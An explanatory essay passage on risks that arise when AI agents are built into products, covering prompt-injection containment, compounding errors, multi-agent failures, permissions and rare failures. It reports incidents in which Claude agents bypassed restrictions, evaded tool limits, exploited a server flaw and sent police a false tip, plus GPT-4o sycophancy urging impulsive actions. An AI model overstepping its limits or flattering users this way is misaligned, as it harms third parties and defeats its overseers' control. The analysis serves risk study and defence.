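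On these facts, the case for holding the vendor responsible is stronger than the case that such users had accepted the extra danger. The users authorised the assistant to act for them, not for anyone who could imitate a click, and the missing check was in Anthropic's code, where no user could add it. The users' setting made the flaw more serious but did not cause it, and the vendor could fix the flaw without removing the setting. The vendor could still reasonably argue that these users had connected the accounts, installed the other extension and turned off the prompt that might have alerted them. It could also argue that it could hardly offer a permission if it had to answer for everything that followed from it.

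The vendor has a better case for leaving a vulnerability open when no complete fix exists. Human testers found that OpenAI's dots sometimes mishandled sensitive information or failed to ask for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. It reports that the changes mitigated the problems in those scenarios. OpenAI then launched dots with some known vulnerabilities unresolved. It reasoned, in part, that the attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of preparation and either advanced techniques or "highly permissive prompts".

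That reasoning correctly treats broad user instructions as one of the conditions for harm, but people are likely to give broad instructions to an agent that OpenAI describes as "built to handle everything". In hazard-log terms, OpenAI has accepted a remaining risk that is controlled partly by how carefully users word their requests. Users who have not read the system card are unlikely to know this.

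### Removing the weakness or containing it

The official advice is to plan for attacks that succeed. David C writes for the NCSC that security teams and "those owning the risk" need to know that prompt injection will remain a risk whatever controls they put in place or products they buy. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. According to TechRepublic's summary of OWASP's guidance, the damage depends largely on the systems, data and permissions available to the agent.

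David C wrote before OpenAI's scores improved greatly. The improvement weakens any claim that training achieves little, but it does not provide the guarantee that programmers have against SQL injection, where the defence holds whatever the attacker types. Willison accepts that the laboratories' training appears to make these attacks much harder and that it offers no such guarantee, and still advises against deploying any system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. For the retailer, a wrong refund costs at most £200 each time, but an email that gives a stranger other customers' addresses cannot be undone.

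To contain prompt injection, the designer should assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and restrict those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. The retailer's payment system already does this when it enforces the £200 limit. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own.

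Under this rule, the retailer's agent could open only the orders of the customer who wrote in. That would block access to most of the data an attacker might want, with little inconvenience to honest customers. It would also stop automatic refunds, because customers have no authority to issue their own refunds. The retailer would have to make an exception for refunds and control them in another way, perhaps by having the payment system check the parcel's status independently. The integrator would probably have to build the restriction on orders, and the retailer would have to ask for it.

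Ordinary software controls can fail too. Fogel told the conference that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already approved. In other cases, the agent's output had changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the agent. Poireault reports that Fogel therefore wants monitoring and automatic shut-off that work as fast as the agent does, and credentials that expire quickly.

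David C similarly advises keeping detailed logs, including the model's full input and output if necessary. Attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. At the retailer, those failures would appear in the integrator's software, while the emails that caused them would be in the retailer's mailbox.

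## Errors that build up over many steps

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, because a long job gives it many chances to make a small mistake. Suppose the retailer has its agent prepare a monthly claim against the delivery company for lost parcels. The agent finds each parcel, matches it to an order, looks up the price and adds it to a total. The job takes 100 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the claim wrong.

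As with resisting a series of injection attempts, the probabilities of success multiply. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened earlier, and nobody repairs the agent's mistakes, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. On a claim that takes 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right will get the whole claim right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a model that gets 99.9% right will do so 90% of the time.

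Now suppose the integrator adds a check after each step that catches and corrects 80% of errors. The model still gets one step in 100 wrong, but only a fifth of those errors remain, so 99.8% of steps end up right and the claim is right 82% of the time.

| Change to the 100-step job at 99% per step | Who can make it | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37% |
| A model that makes a tenth of the errors | Model provider | 90% |
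| A check that corrects 80% of errors | Integrator | 82% |
| Half as many steps | Integrator or retailer | 61% |
| The check and half as many steps | Integrator and retailer | 90% |

Together, the check and the shorter job reduce the chance of a wrong claim as much as the much better model does. The model provider can measure the 1% error rate per step, but the 63% chance of a wrong claim arises only when someone chains 100 unchecked steps together, so it passes the removal test for an integration hazard.

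*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest job a model can do at a required success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of finishing the job, that is about 69 steps if the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 if it does so 99.9% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore allows a job ten times as long. But a retailer would be unlikely to accept a 50% success rate on a claim for money, and if it required 99%, it could trust the better model with only about ten steps.

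### Whether the failure rate is constant

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

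Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents in METR's data have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person (a constant hazard rate, in the statistical sense). Success would then decline exponentially with task length, and an agent's 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

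Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at that time, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and over 20% at 12 hours, where the prediction was 6%.

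In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if it falls. The value of *k* was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, agents do better than Ord had thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

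Short tasks matter more to a business that needs high reliability. If its failure rate were constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to nine minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, that limit would be about half a minute. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to do so.

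The failure rate may only appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 98%. The agent will complete 52% of 100-step tasks and 42% of 200-step tasks. If every step of every task had the same failure rate, 52% success at 100 steps would imply only 27% at 200. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that success curves like Hamilton's cannot rule it out, and that even a failure rate that rises during each task can produce the same curve.

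METR found that among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the retailer's claim is in the group that always fails, running it again will not help, and the average success rate is a poor predictor of the result.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A failure rate per minute estimated from short tasks may therefore be wrong for long ones.

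Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these readings, that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task was 24 steps long, but in only 573 when the same steps opened a 48-step task. A second open model's success rate was 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task than on the same steps alone.

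The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. The experiments tested small models on arithmetic, not agents using tools, but they suggest that a model's *p* depends partly on how much text the scaffolding puts into the input. Splitting the retailer's claim in two might therefore help more than the formula predicts, if somebody checks the subtotal passed from the first half to the second.

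### Earlier mistakes and recovery

The formula also treats steps as independent, so a mistake at step 10 doesn't change the chance of another at step 11. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

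To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation record at a rate they chose. They scored only whether the model added the next number correctly to whatever total it had, so an inherited error did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals in the record rose. Larger models handled the length of the record better but were still affected by the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

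Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. They could also complete many more steps. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate, which means getting about 99.99% of steps right if the error rate is constant. Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. For models without this kind of reasoning, deleting earlier turns from the input reduced the problem, while asking them to verify their own answers did not fully solve it. An integrator can delete those turns in its scaffolding without the model provider's help.

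Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. Real jobs offer many possible actions and often several good plans, and a model that notices and repairs a mistake gets no credit under the measure of an unbroken run.

Current agents do much longer tasks than the ones Ord studied. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), compared with about five hours for the previous version. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

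At a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean one failure in about 3,500 minutes of human work, compared with one in about 85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents are unlikely to achieve this only by making fewer mistakes. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and an agent could hardly finish such a task without noticing and correcting faults along the way. The assumption that agents never recover from errors is now probably the least realistic part of the simple model.

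Recovery raises the chance of success in the same way as the integrator's check, since an error that the agent repairs in time does no damage. But the agent needs some sign that it has made an error, such as a failed test when it is programming. The retailer's agent gets no such sign when it misreads "not delivered: closed", because the payment system accepts the refund and the customer receives an email as usual. The retailer has already paid the refund by the time someone notices the error.

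METR's recent results also show a difference between work with and without a clear signal. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations they produced useful. A week-long horizon on automatically scored tasks is therefore fairly weak evidence about the retailer's claim, unless the retailer can also give the agent a reliable way to detect wrong entries.

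### Several agents on one job

An integrator may divide a job among several agents. At the retailer, one agent might read the email, another track the parcel, a third decide on the refund and a fourth check the decision. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and describe six ways a group of agents can fail.

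| Failure mode | What it might look like at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | The tracking agent reports a delayed parcel as lost, and every later agent acts on the report |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A handover omits the fact that the customer has already had a refund |
| Monoculture collapse | The checking agent runs on the same model and misreads the same message |
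| Conformity bias | One agent doubts that the parcel is lost, then falls in with the others |
| Deficient theory of mind | The refund agent wrongly assumes that the tracking agent has confirmed the loss with the depot |
| Mixed motive dynamics | An agent told to close cases quickly works against one told to limit refunds |

In a cascade, the handover can make an error harder to spot. The tracking agent receives the courier's message, but the refund agent may receive only "parcel lost", with no sign that this began as a guess. A later agent could question the conclusion if it had the original message, so what the integrator chooses to pass along affects how far an error can spread.

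Monoculture and conformity weaken the checks. The 82% figure assumed a check that catches 80% of every kind of error. If the checking agent would make half of the errors too, it catches 80% of the other half, or 40% overall, and the chance of a correct claim drops to 55%. A check by ordinary software or a person, or perhaps by a different model, would share fewer of the agent's errors.

Reid and colleagues limit their guidance to cases where a single organisation controls how all its agents are set up. They cover how to find and analyse failure modes, and leave decisions about severity and treatment to the organisation. Even the retailer's simple arrangement falls partly outside that scope, because the integrator configures the agents and the retailer bears the losses.

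*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed counts of failures. It covers 1,642 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Human annotators identified 14 failure modes and agreed closely on how to apply them (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then labelled traces using the same categories. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the system.

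About 44% of the labelled failures were system design issues, such as an agent that repeats finished steps or does not stop when it should. About 32% arose between agents, such as when one ignored information from another. The remaining 24% were checking failures, in which the system stopped too early or verified the result badly or not at all.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues attribute the first group mainly to how people specified the agents' roles, instructions and stopping rules. As evidence, they changed the design but kept the same model, which raised success by 9.4 percentage points in one case and 15.6 in another. They also attribute poor checking largely to design, since a system needs checks against its overall goal as well as low-level ones. They attribute failures between agents more to the model. Better message formats are often not enough to prevent these failures, because an agent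 must also work out what another agent needs to know.

This is good evidence that design matters, but the split doesn't show how much blame each company deserves. The percentages measure how often each label was applied, not how much loss the failures caused, and a better model might have coped with some of the poor instructions. With failure rates of at least 41%, gains of 9 or 16 points would still leave many failures. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are out of date, though the kinds of failure may not be.

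*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 failure modes to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, failures of checking remained common in every arrangement. When something outside the agent decided when to consult the stronger model, agents often ignored the advice, which was a new problem. They did so much less often on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service conversations and is closer to the retailer's work. An integrator that adds a second model as a safeguard therefore also has to test whether the first model uses its answers.

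*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two short examples from agents that estimated probabilities. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

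*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) pairs each of the three groups of failures with a place for a human check: the instructions given to each agent, the handovers between agents, and the test of whether the joint result is finished. At the retailer, the integrator writes the instructions and builds the handovers. Only the retailer can say what counts as a correct claim, so it would have to supply the final test.

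### What each party measures

Model providers mostly publish success rates on benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Such scores come from running the model in different scaffolding from the one the retailer bought. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of tasks and picks an appropriate one before it measures a model's horizon. It also reports that agents perform substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

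Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group tried six models on its everyday work. None of them, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. An employer can run this kind of test without knowing how the model works, though the result applies mainly to that employer's work.

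The retailer measures finished outcomes, such as how much it pays in refunds, how many customers complain and how many claims the delivery company accepts. These figures include every company's effect on the outcome, but they arrive late and miss some errors. For example, a customer who gets both the kettle and a £60 refund has little reason to complain.

There is often no measurement between the benchmark and the outcome. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports from tests of multi-agent systems that runs with wrong results often finish without raising a definite error. A log of software errors can therefore show no errors even when the work is wrong. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to review the steps of 1,828 runs for "implicit failures". It found 383 of these failures in 165 runs of one system, Magentic-One, and 52 of those 165 runs succeeded.

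These reviews are not yet dependable either. When two people audited 45 of the MASIF runs, they found 21 failures that the reviewing model had missed. In another system, ChatDev, 19 of 42 runs gave the wrong result, but the reviewer had found only one implicit failure in the whole set. A company that counted only failures inside the process would have concluded that ChatDev almost never failed.

For benchmarks, Zhao recommends the simpler method of recording whether each run is still correct at a few points fixed in advance. The retailer's claim has natural checkpoints, such as when the agent has listed the missing parcels but not yet added prices. Checking that list would take records from both companies, because the integrator's software holds the list and the retailer can find out which parcels turned up the next morning.

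## Permissions, autonomy and large user populations

When a company tests a model, its staff choose the tools and write or select most of the conversations. At the retailer, several people each gave the agent a permission for their own reasons, and the users are whoever writes in. Tests rarely reproduce either condition.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file where it would save debugging notes. The compiler also saved statistics on its use, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite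 the bills, which the customer had no right to change.

The compiler was a deputy because it acted for the customer. It was confused because it held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Hardy does not find the fault in the code, which was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. This is an integration hazard under the removal test, because the same code and request do no damage without the permission.

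The retailer's agent has more sources of authority than the compiler had. It might have collected them like this:

| Permission | Who granted it | Why it seemed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Read and answer customers' emails | Customer-service manager | Staff already do this all day |
| Search the company's documents | IT manager | The agent can read the files but not change them |
| Open any order record | Warehouse manager | The agent has to find the order |
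| Look up any parcel the retailer sends | Delivery company | The retailer's staff have the same access |
| Pay refunds of up to £200 | Finance manager | The limit caps each payment |

Each decision was sensible, but together they let strangers question the agent about the company's files, which nobody had decided to allow. Suppose a customer emails to ask whether the £60 kettle will be cheaper next month. The agent searches the documents, finds a draft plan for the January sale and truthfully answers that it will. The customer could not have opened the plan and hid no instructions in the email. The leak is possible only because the IT manager and the customer-service manager each granted a permission, and each may know only about their own.

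Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Even if the model is safe, retrieval can leak private information by giving users access to documents they have no right to see. They therefore want developers to evaluate privacy across the whole application. A test of the model alone would not cover the documents it can retrieve once deployed, such as a retailer's sale plan.

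Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer could have given the compiler a token for one of their own files, but not for the billing file. At the retailer, each email could arrive with a token that opens only that customer's orders and the public help pages. This would work much like the NCSC's rule that an agent's privileges should be reduced to those of whoever wrote the text.

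Matching each access token to its task would be harder for an agent than for a compiler. A programmer can specify the match in code, but a model with several access tokens would choose between them by generating text, so the integrator's ordinary software would have to do the matching. Tymshare had tried a smaller fix that let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some of its applications soon needed more than two.

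### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and autonomy lets it choose among those actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes cases where Claude had a lot of both. In some, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own fetching tool. Federal, state and local government agencies in the United States ran some of the websites.

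The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a made-up sighting of someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic explained that staff had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but that their instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

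The model sent the tip on 18 July. Neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

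Anthropic says all the cases it has found in these categories had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the false tip, though partly because of luck. The police said the tip was marked as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, and Anthropic controlled neither outcome. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. The department processed none of them.

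Anthropic trained the model, gave it a browser, and set up and ran the test for its own purposes, so it was the provider, integrator and deployer. Divided ownership therefore did not cause the false tip. The police department was the only outside party, and it had not agreed to take part. Anthropic could have blocked form submissions or checked the logs sooner without asking another company, but did not, so single ownership is at best a partial remedy.

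Divided responsibility did contribute to some earlier, more serious incidents at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. But according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four incidents Anthropic eventually found came from evaluations built by that partner.

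Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The false tip fits this less well, since nothing had blocked the model. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that the tasks were ordinary, such as web searches, form filling and data collection. Anthropic thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary more clearly might have prevented some failures. Because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, it also relies on training and automatic classifiers.

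An agent that keeps trying after a rejection could get around the retailer's main control on refunds. Suppose the retailer owes a customer £250 and the payment system rejects the refund because it is over £200. The agent might then pay £125 twice. The payment system would enforce its limit correctly both times, and no employee would see the £250 refund, which the retailer wanted a person to approve. The finance manager could prevent this with a limit per order, but only after anticipating the problem.

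After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this precaution works whatever the model does. It is harder for a deployer to copy, because an agent without access to outside services may be of no use to it. The White House also told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Stan.

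The precaution also makes the tests less like real use, and the differences between the two are already hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models in this OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

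A safety test can therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is in use, at least on average. OpenAI is starting to track this gap. A model provider would need records of how an agent behaves in another firm's product to do the same there, and it may not have them.

### Rare exchanges and large numbers

A success rate is also of little use for estimating how often rare failures will occur unless one knows how many people use the product. Suppose a model wrongly reassures someone about a danger in one conversation in 100,000. For example, a customer writes that a heater smells of burning but that it is probably only dust, and the model agrees. Across ten million conversations a day, this happens about 100 times a day. If the retailer has 2,000 conversations a day, it happens there about once every 50 days.

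As with repeated injection attempts, the chance of at least one case in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the rate per conversation.

| Setting | Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Retailer, 30-day trial | 60,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Retailer, 50 days | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Retailer, one year | 730,000 | 7.3 | More than 99% |
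| Model provider, one day | 10,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

The pre-release test would miss the problem nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the provider would need about 300,000 test conversations, and someone would have to recognise the problem when it appeared. It would probably not appear in the retailer's trial, and the staff could reasonably conclude that the agent was safe.

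If the provider can read the conversations and searches for this kind of exchange, it could find 100 a day and notice that the model gives way when customers suggest a comforting explanation. But it may not learn whether the heater caught fire, because the conversation ends before anyone knows. The retailer may learn of the fire from an angry customer or an insurer, but in its own records the exchange is a single odd answer among about 100,000 normal ones. It would take 5,000 deployers of the retailer's size to produce the ten million conversations, and each could dismiss its own case as a one-off.

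An average rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is with a young child, that one in 100 of those is harmful, and that no others are. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, so the provider's figures look the same as before. But a company whose product is used only by young children, with 2,000 conversations a day, would have 20 harmful ones every day.

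### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a system has many users, a problem that affects many conversations can surface quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

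OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

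| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the training had just begun to reward, so it was unlikely to show that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI had to choose between these favourable ratings and the experts' unease. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

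OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI ran the whole product, it could make a quick fix in the system prompt and then a fuller one by replacing the model. If a provider released a similar update to the model behind the retailer's agent, the integrator would have to notice the change and rewrite its own instructions.

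Under the removal test, the flattery itself is mostly a model defect, since it would probably appear in other products. But the harm it could do depended on who was using the model and for what. An overly agreeable model could do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to a customer asking about a parcel. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT was also OpenAI's own product, so again no boundary between companies hid the problem.

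OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and their known limitations. These announcements would also help deployers, who can retest their products after a model changes only if they know about the change. Hsu and Arnesen went further and compared test results with behaviour in production, though they studied how agents handle restrictions, not sycophancy.

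### A general-purpose model in a teddy bear

A toy maker can put a model similar to ChatGPT's in front of a much narrower group than the broad public that used ChatGPT. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys with built-in chatbots. The toys were for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Kumma, a plush bear from the company FoloToy, performed worst. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match, and in some conversations of more than ten minutes it discussed sexual topics in depth, as Combs (2025) reports.

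Kumma used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Along with the match instructions, the bear said that matches were for grown-ups to use carefully. The instructions are the same kind of integration hazard as the drain-cleaner directions. The sexual conversations are less clear-cut because PIRG's testers found that one toy introduced sexual ideas they had not raised, which many adult users would also consider a fault.

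FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that some companies had clearly added guardrails to make their toys more suitable for children than adult chatbots are. The guardrails varied in effectiveness and sometimes broke down entirely. A short check before sale could easily miss a guardrail that fails only in a long conversation, and a child may talk to a favourite toy for much longer than ten minutes.

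PIRG's test shows that these exchanges could happen, but not how often they happen in homes, because its own testers held the conversations and were looking for problems. Still, they found them in one of only four toys, so the problem is unlikely to have been as rare as one conversation in 100,000.

OpenAI's rules did not allow young children to use ChatGPT, but a model can reach them through another company's toy. OpenAI could not tell that a question about matches came from a child unless FoloToy's software passed that information on. FoloToy knew who its customers were. It was also the last company in the chain, and the families who buy its toys do not keep hazard registers. Parents could supervise, but PIRG found that some of the toys had few parental controls. Relying on the child to take precautions is no better, as Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay argued in OPB's *consumer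 and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy as a developer for violating its policies, and FoloToy suspended sales of the bear. FoloToy later changed the toy after an internal safety audit, according to Combs. Both companies therefore had effective controls, but they used them only after an outside group had bought the toy and talked to it. OpenAI's suspension also applied only to FoloToy, so it did not stop another company from putting a different general-purpose model in a toy.

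GPT-4o mini is now several generations old, and newer models may handle children's questions better. PIRG has asked toy makers to disclose which models their toys use and how they make them safe for children, and to let outside researchers test toys before they go on sale. Unless toy makers name the models, a parent who reads that one is unsuitable for children cannot tell whether their child's toy uses it.

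## What each party's hazard analysis can and cannot see

OpenAI and FoloToy each had part of the information needed to register the danger posed by the teddy bear. A hazard can still be missing from every register, and the remedy depends on why it is missing.

### Three ways a hazard goes unregistered

Sometimes no company saw the hazard. The delivery company introduced the message "not delivered: closed" without knowing that software would pay refunds because of it, and the other three companies did not know the message existed. More diligence by any one company might not have helped, because each lacked a fact that another held.

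Sometimes a party identifies a hazard but excludes it by assuming how the system will be used. Suppose the model provider's analysts realise their model can misread terse messages. They record the assumption that customers will have a person approve payments, then close the entry as out of scope. The retailer's agent pays up to £200 without approval, so the assumption is false there, but nobody at the retailer has read it.

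In other cases, one party records a hazard but relies on another to apply the control (a transferred control), and the other party never does. The integrator might list "agent refunds parcels that are only delayed", build a setting that sends unclear cases to staff, and describe the setting in its manual. If the retailer never turns the setting on, the integrator's register still lists the hazard as controlled, while the retailer's doesn't list it. The hazard is then registered only by a company that cannot tell whether the control is in use.

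The retailer's payment records would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator would have to read all four companies' registers to learn whether they needed to share more information, check an assumption or confirm a setting.

### The model provider

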